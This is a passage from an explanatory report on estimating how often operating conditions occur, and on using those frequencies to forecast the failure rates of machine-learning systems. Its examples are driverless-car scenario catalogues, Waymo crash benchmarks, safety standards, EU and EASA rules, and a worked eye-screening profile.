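The most direct proposal for adding frequencies is in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020), which suggests storing two numbers with each entry in MUSICC, a British catalogue of test scenarios. The first is the exposure, e, which is how often a general scenario such as "another car cuts in" occurs, per hour or as a share of driving time. The second is p(x), the probability of each specific version of the scenario, such as a cut-in with a 12-metre gap at 90 km/h.

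If f(x) is the chance that the car causes a harmful event in version x, the scenario causes such events at a rate of

e × Σ p(x) f(x)

per hour. This has the same structure as the formula for failures within one operation, with exposure in the role of Musa's frequencies. The paper assumes that somebody else has already calculated e and p(x), which is the hard part.

Its pass rule sets a separate maximum rate of harmful events for each general scenario. A car that just meets the limit in each of 100 scenarios would cause harmful events at 100 times the limit overall. Splitting a scenario also makes the test easier to pass. If "cut-in" fails, a developer could divide it into "cut-in from the left" and "cut-in from the right", each with about half the exposure, and both might pass. Limiting the total rate across all scenarios would remove both problems, provided the scenarios don't overlap.

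### Detecting that the car has left its domain

Excluding a condition from the operational design domain keeps it out of the operational profile only if the car detects the condition. The National Academies describe a car that may drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather. The car can get its position from satellites, but it needs a camera and a learned model to detect darkness and fog. That model makes mistakes, so the car will sometimes keep driving itself outside its domain.

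How much this matters depends on frequencies that the ODD doesn't record. Suppose conditions are outside the domain for 1 percent of driving hours, and the detector misses 5 percent of these hours and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of the others. About two thirds of all alarms are then false, which will annoy passengers. The car also spends 0.05 percent of its hours driving outside the domain undetected. If it is 1,000 times more likely to fail there, those hours add about half as many failures as all the permitted hours together. If conditions are outside the domain for 3 percent of hours instead, the undetected hours add about one and a half times as many failures as the permitted hours.

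The calculation optimistically treats the detector's mistakes as unrelated to the car's other mistakes. For example, thin fog can hide a pedestrian in an image that still looks like a clear view of an empty road. The detector and the pedestrian recogniser would then both fail on that image.

To train a detector that recognizes when a car has left its domain, the National Academies advise engineers to "surround" the domain with examples of every way of leaving it. They consider this detector easier to evaluate than one for new kinds of object, because separate teams can each specify and collect test data from outside the boundary. But the measured error rate is valid only if those data resemble the departures that the car will meet, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can check this before deployment. ISO 34503 doesn't cover how to monitor the conditions it lists.

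### From recorded drives to a catalogue

A scenario catalogue starts from recordings of traffic. De Gelder and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO distinguish a scenario category, such as "cut-in", from a scenario, which is one measured example of it. Software labels each vehicle in the recording with tags such as "changing lane" or "leading vehicle", each with a start and an end time. It then searches for combinations of tags. To find a cut-in, it looks for a vehicle that becomes the leading vehicle while changing lane.

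Their 2024 study used highD, a collection of drone videos from six places on German motorways. The team treated each vehicle as the ego vehicle, the one whose surroundings the scenario describes. This produced 109,986 short drives and more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, from 102,308 cases of following a vehicle at steady speed to 819 of merging between two others.

These records aren't independent. When 30 cars brake one after another in a traffic jam, the catalogue gains 29 records of "leading vehicle decelerating" from a single jam. The design effect for cars out on the same evening applies here too, and six stretches of motorway are a small sample of roads.

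The counts also depend on details of the extraction. De Gelder and colleagues found 2,992 cut-ins in highD, while *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (2025) used 2,916 from the same videos. Filtering can have a much larger effect. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) used 362 of the 2,992 cut-ins in its experiment. Of 20,351 cases in which the vehicle ahead slowed down, it kept the 482 with braking above 2 m/s². Such filtering makes sense for a test, because most braking is gentle and any competent system can handle it. But a catalogue that lists only the 482 no longer shows that hard braking made up 2.4 percent of cases. A later forecast requires the original count and the hours of driving it came from.

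The next step is to describe how the scenarios in a category vary. For a cut-in, the usual parameters are the gap between the two vehicles and their speeds. With enough data, a team can estimate how often each combination of values occurs by counting. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) did this for gap and closing speed, using 414,770 cut-ins from a University of Michigan driving study. It divided the combinations into about 3,400 cells, with an average of about 120 cut-ins per cell. It then combined each cell's frequency with a measure of how hard the manoeuvre is, and put the top 342 cells in its test library. With only a few hundred cut-ins, most cells would be empty, and the team would have to fit a smooth density, as the Liverpool group did for its square of traffic lights.

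### What 63 hours of driving can establish

A 2021 United Nations regulation on cars that keep their lane automatically gives such catalogues a legal use. It requires that these cars cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) tried to quantify both criteria in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*.

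They used 63 hours of data from one car with three radars and a camera. Twenty experienced drivers each drove a 50-kilometre route six times, on town streets, country roads and motorways. (That makes 6,000 kilometres at an average of 95 km/h, which seems fast for a route with town streets. If the driving really took longer, the hourly rates below are too high.)

The team then simulated 10,000 examples of each scenario with a model of a skilled, attentive driver, and ran more simulations focused on the dangerous cases. The last column gives the resulting estimate of how often the simulated driver crashes.

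| Scenario | Found in 63 hours | Per hour | Chance of a collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 1,300 | 20.6 | 0.078% |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 297 | 4.7 | 0.21% |
| Car approaches a slower vehicle | 291 | 4.6 | 0.0003% |

The "per hour" column is the exposure. Sampling error alone adds only modest uncertainty. If the 297 cut-ins were independent, the true rate on this route would probably be between 4.2 and 5.3 per hour.

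To decide which cut-ins are foreseeable, the team described each by its gap, the car's speed and the ratio of the two vehicles' speeds. It fitted a density to these three numbers and looked for a range that satisfies

exposure × (1 − P(parameters in range)) = ε

where ε is how often per hour the car may meet something outside the range. With ε at one in ten hours, the range has to contain 97.9 percent of cut-ins. One solution covers gaps down to 3.1 metres and vehicles that travel at 70 percent of the car's speed or more. With ε at one in 100 hours, the range extends to gaps of 0.9 metres and vehicles at 10 percent of the car's speed.

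The stricter result rests on very little evidence, because the team would expect fewer than one such cut-in in 63 hours. Beyond the most extreme recorded cut-in, the density depends on the bell curve that the method places on each data point. A second method, which fits a standard curve to the most extreme tenth of the data, put the speed limit at 42 percent instead of 10. The second method considers only the speed ratio, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between them is a reason for caution. De Gelder and Op den Camp make the same point, and estimate that a team needs roughly 1/ε hours of data, which would be a million hours of recordings for events that occur once in a million hours.

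Multiplying exposure by the chance of a collision, which the paper doesn't do, gives the simulated driver 20.6 × 0.00078 + 4.7 × 0.0021 = 0.026 collisions per hour. That is one every 39 hours, or about every 2,300 miles at the study's average speed. American drivers have one reported crash per 526,000 miles, by the figures that Kalra and Paddock used, so a car that only matched the simulated driver would be far too dangerous to sell. Unreported minor collisions can hardly explain a factor of more than 200. Either the simulated driver is much worse than a real one, perhaps because it doesn't anticipate danger, or the fitted density contains dangerous combinations that real drivers avoid. De Gelder and Op den Camp deliberately chose a simple driver model and ask for more research on how realistic it is.

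The recordings also come from daytime drives in good weather on a single route. The exposures suit an ODD with the same limits, and the researchers note that applying them to any other ODD needs further arguments. The catalogue supplies two parts of a profile, the frequency of each category and the variation within it, but only for the recorded roads and conditions.

### When a catalogue counts as complete

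Catalogues usually come with a measure of coverage. De Gelder and colleagues propose four in their 2024 study. The one that refers to the ODD uses a set of tags L, such as "truck" or "changing lane left", and a set of scenario categories C. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, then

coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

with the sum over all pairs of tag and category. The team chooses n, the number of examples it wants of each pair. With 18 tags and ten categories, highD had full coverage at n = 10, because even the rarest pair occurred 12 times.

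The formula is designed to disregard frequency above n, so a pair with 102,308 examples counts as much as a pair with 12. This is reasonable for deciding what to record next, but it means a catalogue with 100 percent coverage may still contain no usable frequencies.

Full coverage also depends on which tags are used. The 18 tags describe the types, positions and movements of nearby vehicles, but not the weather. If the ODD also allowed heavy rain and the recordings contained none, coverage would still be 100 percent. Adding a tag for heavy rain would lower it only to 94.7 percent, because 18 of the 19 tags would still have enough examples.

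The other three measures quantify how much of the recorded traffic the categories describe. In highD, at least one of the ten scenario categories applied about 75 percent of the time. In the remaining 25 percent, no nearby vehicle fitted any category. Adding the category "no leading vehicle" would raise coverage to 100 percent without any new recordings. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would do the same. False detections can also raise the score. The researchers therefore distinguish coverage from completeness, which means that no relevant detail is missing, and leave measuring completeness to future work.

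Researchers who search for dangerous scenarios have a similar problem. According to the review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), methods that group scenarios into clusters can claim coverage only if the list of features used to form the clusters is complete. Researchers who start from accident records or reconstructions don't explicitly discuss coverage. A team making a forecast needs the probability that the next trip will bring something outside the catalogue, which it could estimate with the Good–Turing method.

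The National Academies recommend using catalogues differently, by breaking the domain into scenarios and setting a separate accuracy target for each, with its own training and test data. This keeps training from improving accuracy on common scenarios at the expense of rare ones. The more even the resulting error rates are, the less it matters if the estimated scenario frequencies are wrong. The assumed frequencies still affect a later stage, however, because a model also has to output probabilities that indicate its certainty, and the National Academies note that engineers still calibrate these for an assumed distribution of use.

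### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken. For example, a camera with no fault may still fail to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Its goal is to shrink the two hazardous groups.

For a known hazardous scenario, the developer can test how the car behaves, improve the system or exclude the conditions from the ODD. The developer first has to find an unknown hazardous scenario, through long test drives, randomised simulations or analysis of what could confuse the sensors. Similarly, the pneumothorax model's weakness on patients without a chest drain was an unknown hazard in the hospital study until a radiologist looked through the model's mistakes.

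The failure probability splits along the same line:

λ = Σ pₛ fₛ (known scenarios) + Σ pₛ fₛ (unknown scenarios)

where pₛ is how common scenario s is and fₛ is the chance of failure in it. Discovering a hazard moves its term from the second sum to the first, and λ stays the same until somebody fixes the problem. A long list of discoveries therefore doesn't show that the car has become safe, or that few hazards remain. It may only show that the search was good.

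Under ISO 21448, a developer sets acceptance criteria, such as a maximum rate of harmful events, and validation targets, such as a distance to drive without one. This part of the standard depends on exposure, because tests full of difficult scenarios can show how often harm will occur on ordinary roads only if the developer knows how common those scenarios are. The standard doesn't supply these frequencies, so the developer has to get them from recorded drives or accident statistics, neither of which helps much with unknown scenarios.

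### Arguing that a change will not matter

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, organises evidence of this kind into a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes how the team starts with the safety requirements of the whole system and works through six stages, from setting the scope to deployment. Each stage ends with a written argument and the evidence for it, and the team may return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem. The safety case supports the claim that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

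The word "given" matters because the environment may change after launch. In *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025), Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues argue that AMLAS doesn't sufficiently address changes such as frost or dimmer light, and propose an extension called AMLAS-r. They define a learned component as reliable if such changes leave its performance "reasonably unaffected". Developers would have to argue that a component is reliable before deployment, alongside the rest of the safety case.

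This meaning of reliability differs from Musa's, and it offers a way to forecast errors without the missing frequencies. Suppose a team can show that dim light raises a model's error rate by at most 1 percentage point. If 35 percent of images change from clear to dim, as between the two invented eye clinics, the overall error rate rises by at most 0.35 points. The team can give a useful forecast for the second clinic without knowing how many of its images are dim. In the original example, dim light raised the error rate by 18 points, so the forecast depended heavily on the share of dim images.

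The argument works only for changes that somebody has thought of and can reproduce in a test. Engineers can darken an image or add artificial frost, but they can't easily edit existing images to show a new kind of scooter or a citywide power cut. Someone also has to decide how much loss of performance is "reasonable". A 1-point drop in accuracy may not matter for a model that errs on 5 percent of images, but a model that errs on 0.1 percent would make eleven times as many mistakes.

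### What the rules ask of data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk AI systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and to have "the appropriate statistical properties". The data must also take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires.

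These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Article 10 would rule out testing an eye-screening model only on sharp photographs from a university hospital if the buyers are busy clinics with poor light. But it doesn't require the developer to state how often each condition occurs. The article's word "representative" suggests that conditions should appear in the right proportions, and a strict assessor could ask to see those proportions, while a lenient one might accept a few examples of each condition. The article applies the same word to training and test data, although extra examples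 of a rare disease can improve a training set and distort a test set.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is writing its own rules. Its plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, presents it as a response to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 10. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the first proposal set out a general framework for systems that assist people or work with them. A second, planned for 2026, would apply that framework to individual areas of aviation. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) described the agency as still moving towards those more specific requirements.

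In a 2026 discussion paper for aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that a system works "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". Developers also have to control the "quality and representativeness" of their data. A two-year project funded by EASA produced a guide to choosing methods for measuring whether data are complete and representative, and looked at how to handle unusual cases.

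EASA's approach comes closer to an operational profile than a car's ODD does. The agency bases its rules on a concept paper about machine learning that assists people or works with them. The paper separates the domain of the whole system from the ODD of its learned component, and describes that ODD by the distribution of each operating parameter as well as its range. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a way to define both domains because, it says, developers had no further guidance on them.

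A separate distribution for each parameter would still not record how often conditions occur together. Suppose a learned system helps pilots find the runway, and 10 percent of landings happen with the sun low and 10 percent on a wet runway. Together these conditions produce blinding reflections, and they could coincide in anything from 0 to 10 percent of landings. If the system fails on one in 100 of those landings and almost never otherwise, its failure probability is somewhere between nearly zero and one in 1,000, and both figures are consistent with the same declared domain.

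## What a usable replacement would have to contain

The forecast for the runway system ranged so widely because nobody had recorded how often a low sun and a wet runway coincide. For other systems, a different fact is missing. The list below sets out what a team would have to record before a test result could support a forecast. It is a synthesis of the failures and repairs covered so far, not an existing standard.

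### Eight elements

1. A unit of exposure, such as an eye, a patient, a mile or a trip. If a model misjudges 2 percent of eyes and its mistakes are independent, about 4 percent of patients get a wrong result for at least one eye. A reader who doesn't know the unit can be wrong by a factor of two even if every measurement is right.

2. Situations, described by causes that affect the model's errors. "Small pupil, bright room" is a useful entry, and "photograph taken on a Tuesday" probably isn't. With the wrong entries, a team can measure every frequency exactly and learn nothing about risk. The National Academies suggest that several teams write requirements independently, and treat agreement between them as a good sign. The overlap also gives a rough idea of what is missing. If one team lists 40 situations, another lists 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50,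 so the combined list of 46 lacks about four. This is too optimistic if both teams overlook the same things, as most people would have overlooked the snow behind the bears.

3. The frequency of each situation, with its uncertainty, for a stated place and period. Some combinations, such as the low sun and the wet runway, need their own frequencies. Without a stated place, a buyer may apply one clinic's error rate to another clinic with much darker rooms.

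4. A model of capture, which gives the probability that each situation produces each kind of input. Without one, a team that buys a new camera has to measure everything again, even if its patients are the same.

5. The dependence between successive inputs. If 15 percent of photographs are dim, there could be 15 in every hundred, or a broken blind could spoil every photograph on 15 percent of days. The average error rate is the same. But if the model errs on 20 percent of dim images, a clinic that takes 100 photographs a day gets about 20 wrong answers on each bad day, which could overwhelm the people who check them.

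6. The unseen share. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that it is zero.

7. The correct response to each situation and the severity of each failure. The right response to an unreadable photograph may be to reject it. If the record doesn't specify this, one team will count a rejection as a success and another will count it as a failure. Severity matters because the National Academies want error rates to be much lower in scenarios where a mistake does more harm, and a team can't set such targets without knowing the harm.

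8. The conditions under which the profile expires, such as a new camera, a new referral rule or a new version of the model. Without them, an old figure stays in use because nobody has a reason to withdraw it.

Musa's operational profile has the second and third elements in a simple form.

### Adjusting for place and time on the road

Research on driverless cars shows how much the third element can matter. To judge whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, researchers need a human crash rate for the same kind of driving. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that the rate at which drivers are involved in fatal crashes on surface streets is 8.4 times as high in Memphis as in Boston. A national average would be about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's.

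Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, calculated what the human crash rate would be if people drove in the same places as Waymo's cars. They work for Waymo, but used public data on human crashes and traffic. Their method divides driving into slices, such as squares on a map, and computes

benchmark = Σ mₛ (cₛ / hₛ) / Σ mₛ

Here hₛ is the miles people drove in slice s, cₛ is the number of their vehicles that crashed there, and mₛ is the miles Waymo's cars drove there. This is importance weighting again, with map squares in place of clear and dim images.

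The human and driverless crash rates must use the same unit, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo reports that in 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A driverless fleet counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 would make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

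Chen and colleagues divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and weighted them by 21.9 million Waymo miles. In San Francisco, the weighting raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, a factor of 1.38. The factor was 1.21 in Los Angeles and 1.14 in the county around Phoenix.

They also adjusted for time of day in San Francisco, using human traffic figures from 2016:

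| Time of day | Share of Waymo's miles | Share of human miles | Human crash rate (average = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 a.m. to 6 a.m. | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 a.m. to 9 a.m. | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
| 9 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 p.m. to 3 a.m. | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

The last column averages 1.00 when weighted by human miles, as it should. It averages 1.08 when weighted by Waymo's miles, close to the published factor of 1.07. The second average is higher because Waymo's cars drive less in the safe morning hours and more in the evening, when people crash more often.

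Chen and colleagues could adjust for place or time, but not both at once. The latest version, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, adjusts for both using more detailed traffic data. It covers four counties and 127 million Waymo miles up to September 2025. Human drivers who drove where and when Waymo does would crash between 1.41 and 1.71 times as often as the overall population. Compared with that adjusted benchmark, Waymo had 82 percent fewer vehicles in injury crashes and 90 percent fewer in crashes with a serious or fatal injury.

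The adjustment strengthens Waymo's result but isn't needed to establish it. An 82 percent reduction means that Waymo's rate is 0.18 times the adjusted benchmark. If the adjustment factor for injury crashes is between 1.41 and 1.71, Waymo's rate is 0.25 to 0.31 times the unadjusted benchmark, which is still a reduction of 69 to 75 percent.

The adjustment can matter a great deal when the difference is smaller. In *Rise of the machines*, an independent study at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with human crashes in the same urban areas and years, but did not match them by time of day. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 percent lower. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the rates by city: 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, 35 percent lower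 in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Applying the factor of 1.38 to San Francisco would change the result from 35 percent lower to 53 percent lower. This correction is rough because IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, whereas Chen and colleagues calculated their factor for the county.

The adjustment sometimes makes Waymo look worse. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset neighbourhood, where people crash less often than in the rest of the city. The adjustment factor was then below 1, so a citywide benchmark made the cars look safer than they were. The factor rose above 1 as the service spread to busier districts. A profile from early 2023 would therefore have been out of date within months, which is why the eighth element matters.

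Waymo's public safety figures up to June 2026 adjust for place but not for time of day, because the human mileage data behind them are annual averages. Chen and colleagues couldn't adjust for weather because they found no data on how many miles people drive in severe weather. The adjustment for place also doesn't remove differences within a map cell, for example if Waymo's cars use the main road and most residents use the side streets.

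This kind of comparison is impossible for other driverless fleets because American companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage. Among driverless vehicles' crashes, the share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on which crashes counted as serious enough to report. But a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so this method can't show which fleet is safer.

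### Human risk and the model's risk

These benchmarks measure how dangerous each place is for human drivers. To forecast Waymo's own crash rate in a new city, a team needs to know how dangerous the city is for Waymo's cars, which may be quite different. Waymo's latest figures for injury crashes give an indication:

| City or area | Human vehicles in injury crashes, per million miles | Waymo's vehicles |
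| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 |

The human rate is 3.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's rate is only 1.2 times as high. Los Angeles has one of the lowest human rates, but Waymo's rate is highest there. Some of this is chance, since the figure for Atlanta is based on only about seven crashes. Still, multiplying Waymo's Phoenix rate by the ratio of human rates would have predicted a rate of 1.93 for San Francisco, almost three times the actual figure.

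The types of crash suggest why. Of Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, compared with about one sixth of injury crashes in the human benchmark. Waymo had 48 percent fewer of these collisions than the benchmark, but 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often.

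The hour of the day is a good category for human drivers because it indicates how dark it is and how likely they are to be tired or drunk. A driverless car doesn't get tired or drunk, although the drivers around it do. A profile for Waymo's cars should probably record how closely other drivers follow them, which may vary between cities differently from drunk driving.

Even a correct rate per mile may not show who was exposed to harm. In Jang's data, someone was hurt in 28 percent of driverless crashes and 66 percent of crashes of human-driven vehicles. But 52 percent of the vehicles in the driverless crashes had no passenger who could be hurt. Among crashes of occupied driverless cars, the share with an injury was 44 percent, so empty vehicles account for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity. Jang warns that this correction has its own bias, because a car with a passenger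 may take different routes at different times from a car on its way to a pickup.

The definition of failure needs the same scrutiny. Counting only crashes leaves out other failures, such as those in the San Francisco power cut. Streetsblog (2026) lists driverless cars that block emergency vehicles, pass school buses or stop in bike lanes.

### A worked profile for an eye clinic

The following figures for an eye-screening clinic are invented. The unit is one photograph. The clinic divides its photographs into clear images, dim images and images from patients with a second eye disease. It estimates that 1 percent of photographs come from situations it has never seen. It has no error rate for those photographs, so it assumes the model fails on all of them.

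| Situation | Share of photographs | Error rate | Contribution to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear image | 80% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Dim image | 15% | 20% | 3.0% |
| Second eye disease | 4% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Unseen situation | 1% | 100% (assumed) | 1.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 6.8% |

Without the unseen share, the other shares would have to add up to 100 percent, and the forecast would be 5.9 percent. If the share of dim images doubled to 30 percent and the share of clear ones fell by the same amount, the forecast would rise to 1.3 + 6.0 + 1.2 + 1.0 = 9.5 percent.

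The clinic can now work out which figure most needs better data. Suppose it measured the error rates on 800 clear images, 150 dim ones and 40 from patients with the second disease. The sampling errors in these rates add about 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 percentage points of uncertainty to the total (one standard error each). The unseen share is less certain. If it is estimated from ten types that each occurred once in 1,000 photographs, it could plausibly be from 0.5 to 1.8 percent, and its contribution to the total would vary by the same amount.

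The share of dim images matters more than any of these, since doubling it would add 2.7 points. It is also the easiest estimate to improve, because a program can measure the brightness of every photograph without a specialist. The clinic should therefore monitor brightness daily and spend its labelling budget on the other figures. Labelling one more dim image reduces the variance of the total about 8 times as much as labelling a clear one, and labelling an image that shows the second disease reduces it about 11 times as much.

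Weighting mistakes by severity could change the priorities. Suppose a missed disease does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary referral, every mistake on the second disease is a miss, and all other mistakes are unnecessary referrals. The second disease then accounts for 18 percent of the mistakes but 68 percent of the harm. Its error rate of 30 percent, measured on only 40 photographs, becomes the figure that most needs work.

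A model of how photographs are captured would let the clinic predict the effect of a change before making it. Suppose 20 percent of patients have small pupils, and 55 percent of their photographs are dim, compared with 5 percent for everyone else. Then 0.20 × 0.55 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 15 percent of all photographs are dim, as in the table. If drops widened the small pupils enough to make those patients' photographs as good as everyone else's, dim photographs would fall to 5 percent and the total to 5.0 percent. If the clinic instead began to see older patients, 40 percent of them with small pupils, dim photographs would rise to 25 percent and the total to 8.6 percent. Without the model, the clinic would know only that its old figure of 15 percent no longer applied.

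The same arithmetic determines when the profile expires. Each percentage point of images that moves from clear to dim adds 0.18 points to the total. If the clinic can accept a total of 8 percent, the profile expires when dim images exceed about 21.7 percent of all images. That limit assumes dim images stay as hard as they were, so the clinic also needs to re-label a few of them from time to time to check this.

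### One figure with stated assumptions

Few teams will be able to fill in all eight elements, and researchers disagree about how to handle an incomplete profile. Zhao, Strigini and their colleagues estimate a single reliability figure and state the assumptions behind it.

Dong and colleagues use such a figure in a safety argument for a whole system. They start with the hazards of, say, an underwater robot, and trace each one back through a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause it. From the tree and a safety target for the whole robot, they derive a limit on how often the learned component may fail. The target could be that the robot is at least as safe as the system or person it replaces. They then compare the limit with the estimated probability that the model misclassifies a random input.

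Dong and colleagues also propose a way to obtain the prior confidence that conservative Bayesian inference needs but doesn't provide. They would derive it from the operational profile and from tests of how the model responds to small changes in its inputs. That makes the prior easier to examine, but the prior is only as good as their estimate of λ, which can be far too low in regions without data.

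A single figure is useful because a buyer can compare it with another product's figure or with the error rate of human graders, and can see which assumption to challenge. In the clinic's profile, someone who doubts that unseen situations are only 1 percent of the total can raise their share to 3 percent, lower the share of clear images by 2 percentage points, and get a new figure of 8.8 percent.

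Most of the cost comes from representative data and expert labels, and it rises steeply as the reliability target gets stricter. The approach works best for a stable service with a good log, a reliable test oracle and a target of around one failure in a hundred or a thousand. It works poorly when one cause affects many users at once.

### A safety argument and a watch for surprises

Philip Koopman, an engineer known for his work on driverless car safety, relies more on a structured safety argument and on monitoring in the field. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, takes the same approach. According to the National Academies, the standard requires developers to support each safety claim with evidence and reasoning, and to cover design decisions, risk assessments, tests and the measures that reduce each risk. After launch, surprises are the most informative evidence, because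 they show that some claim in the argument was wrong.

The National Academies give a strong reason for this approach. A team can measure how well a novelty detector works only on novelties it already has, and only monitoring after deployment can show whether these resemble the ones the system will encounter.

A safety argument can also include claims that can't be expressed as a rate per input. For a taxi fleet, one might be "staff answer every car's request for help within a minute". Before the San Francisco power cut, an analyst could have tested that claim against the number of cars and staff, without knowing how often a whole district loses power. Monitoring waiting times during smaller outages might also have given some warning.

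But a surprise means little without a forecast to compare it with. The clinic expects 1 percent of its photographs to come from unseen situations, or two in every 200. If seven or more in 200 do, the profile is almost certainly wrong, since this would happen only about 0.4 percent of the time if the profile were right. Without the 1 percent forecast, the clinic couldn't tell whether seven was a lot. A safety argument without frequencies also gives little help in deciding which of two surprises to deal with first.

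Monitoring takes a lot of work, and the records are often poor. Teoh and colleagues had to read the narrative of each driverless crash and decide whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They judged that only 22 percent of 736 crashes were, or might have been, serious enough to report. They call this case-by-case review unsustainable as fleets grow, and IIHS concludes that current data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

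Jang had a language model read the narratives instead, which is much faster but introduces other errors. The model identified the crash type correctly in 74 percent of the cases Jang could check. The operators also write the narratives themselves. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the driverless vehicle had struck the other one, but the model concluded this from the narrative in only seven. A monitoring system that relied on those texts would miss many of the crashes an engineer most needs to study.

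The greatest harm falls on whoever is present when the surprise happens. That may be acceptable if the system can respond cautiously, as when a car slows down for an object it can't identify. It is harder to accept in eye screening, where a missed disease may go unnoticed until the patient loses some sight. The approach therefore works best in open settings where surprises are easy to notice and early ones do little harm. Waymo uses both kinds of evidence. It uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and publishes crash comparisons afterwards.

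### A guarantee over many profiles

Distributionally robust methods don't require the team to know the exact profile. The team specifies a set 𝒫 of plausible profiles and finds the highest failure probability among them:

λ_max = max Σ pₛ fₛ, over all profiles p in 𝒫

If λ_max is acceptable, the model is acceptable under every profile in the set. Developers can also train a model to reduce this worst case instead of the average.

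Suppose the eye clinic believes that dim images make up 10 to 40 percent of its photographs, the second disease 2 to 8 percent and unseen situations 0.5 to 2 percent, and the rest are clear images. The worst profile within these ranges puts all three at their maximum, which leaves 50 percent for clear images. The failure probability is then 1.0 + 8.0 + 2.4 + 2.0 = 13.4 percent, about twice the original forecast.

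The guarantee depends mostly on which set of profiles is chosen. The clinic could instead allow any profile within a total variation distance of 0.15 of its own. The worst case would then move 15 percent of photographs from clear images to unseen situations and give a failure probability of 21.5 percent. The clinic's staff may not believe that unseen situations could become that common. A set that is too wide makes the guarantee useless, but the guarantee may not hold if the set is too narrow to include the profile the system meets in use. Ranges based on observed causes, such as the darkest and brightest clinics in a region, are easier to defend than a single distance.

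The National Academies ask for something close to the widest possible set of situations. They conclude that learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, and that developers must redesign them to keep verified accuracy throughout the operational domain. This is hard because developers need enough data on every rare situation to train and test the model there. The standard also doesn't cover situations missing from the domain's description.

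To compare a robust choice with one based on a single figure, suppose the clinic can buy one of two models. Model A has the error rates in the profile above. Model B is worse on clear images, where it errs 5 percent of the time, but it errs on only 10 percent of dim images and 15 percent of images with the second disease. The clinic assumes that both models fail on everything unseen.

| Profile | Model A | Model B |
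| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic's best estimate | 6.8% | 7.1% |
| Dim images doubled to 30% | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| Worst profile in the clinic's ranges | 13.4% | 9.7% |

A clinic would choose model A if it looked only at the best estimate and model B if it looked only at the worst case. The models perform equally well when about 17.3 percent of photographs are dim, which is only 2.3 percentage points above the estimate. A clinic that can't measure brightness should choose B, because B does 0.3 points worse than A if the estimate is right but 1.6 points better if the share of dim images doubles. A clinic that has measured brightness through a whole winter and found that the share of dim images held steady at 15 percent has good reason to choose A.

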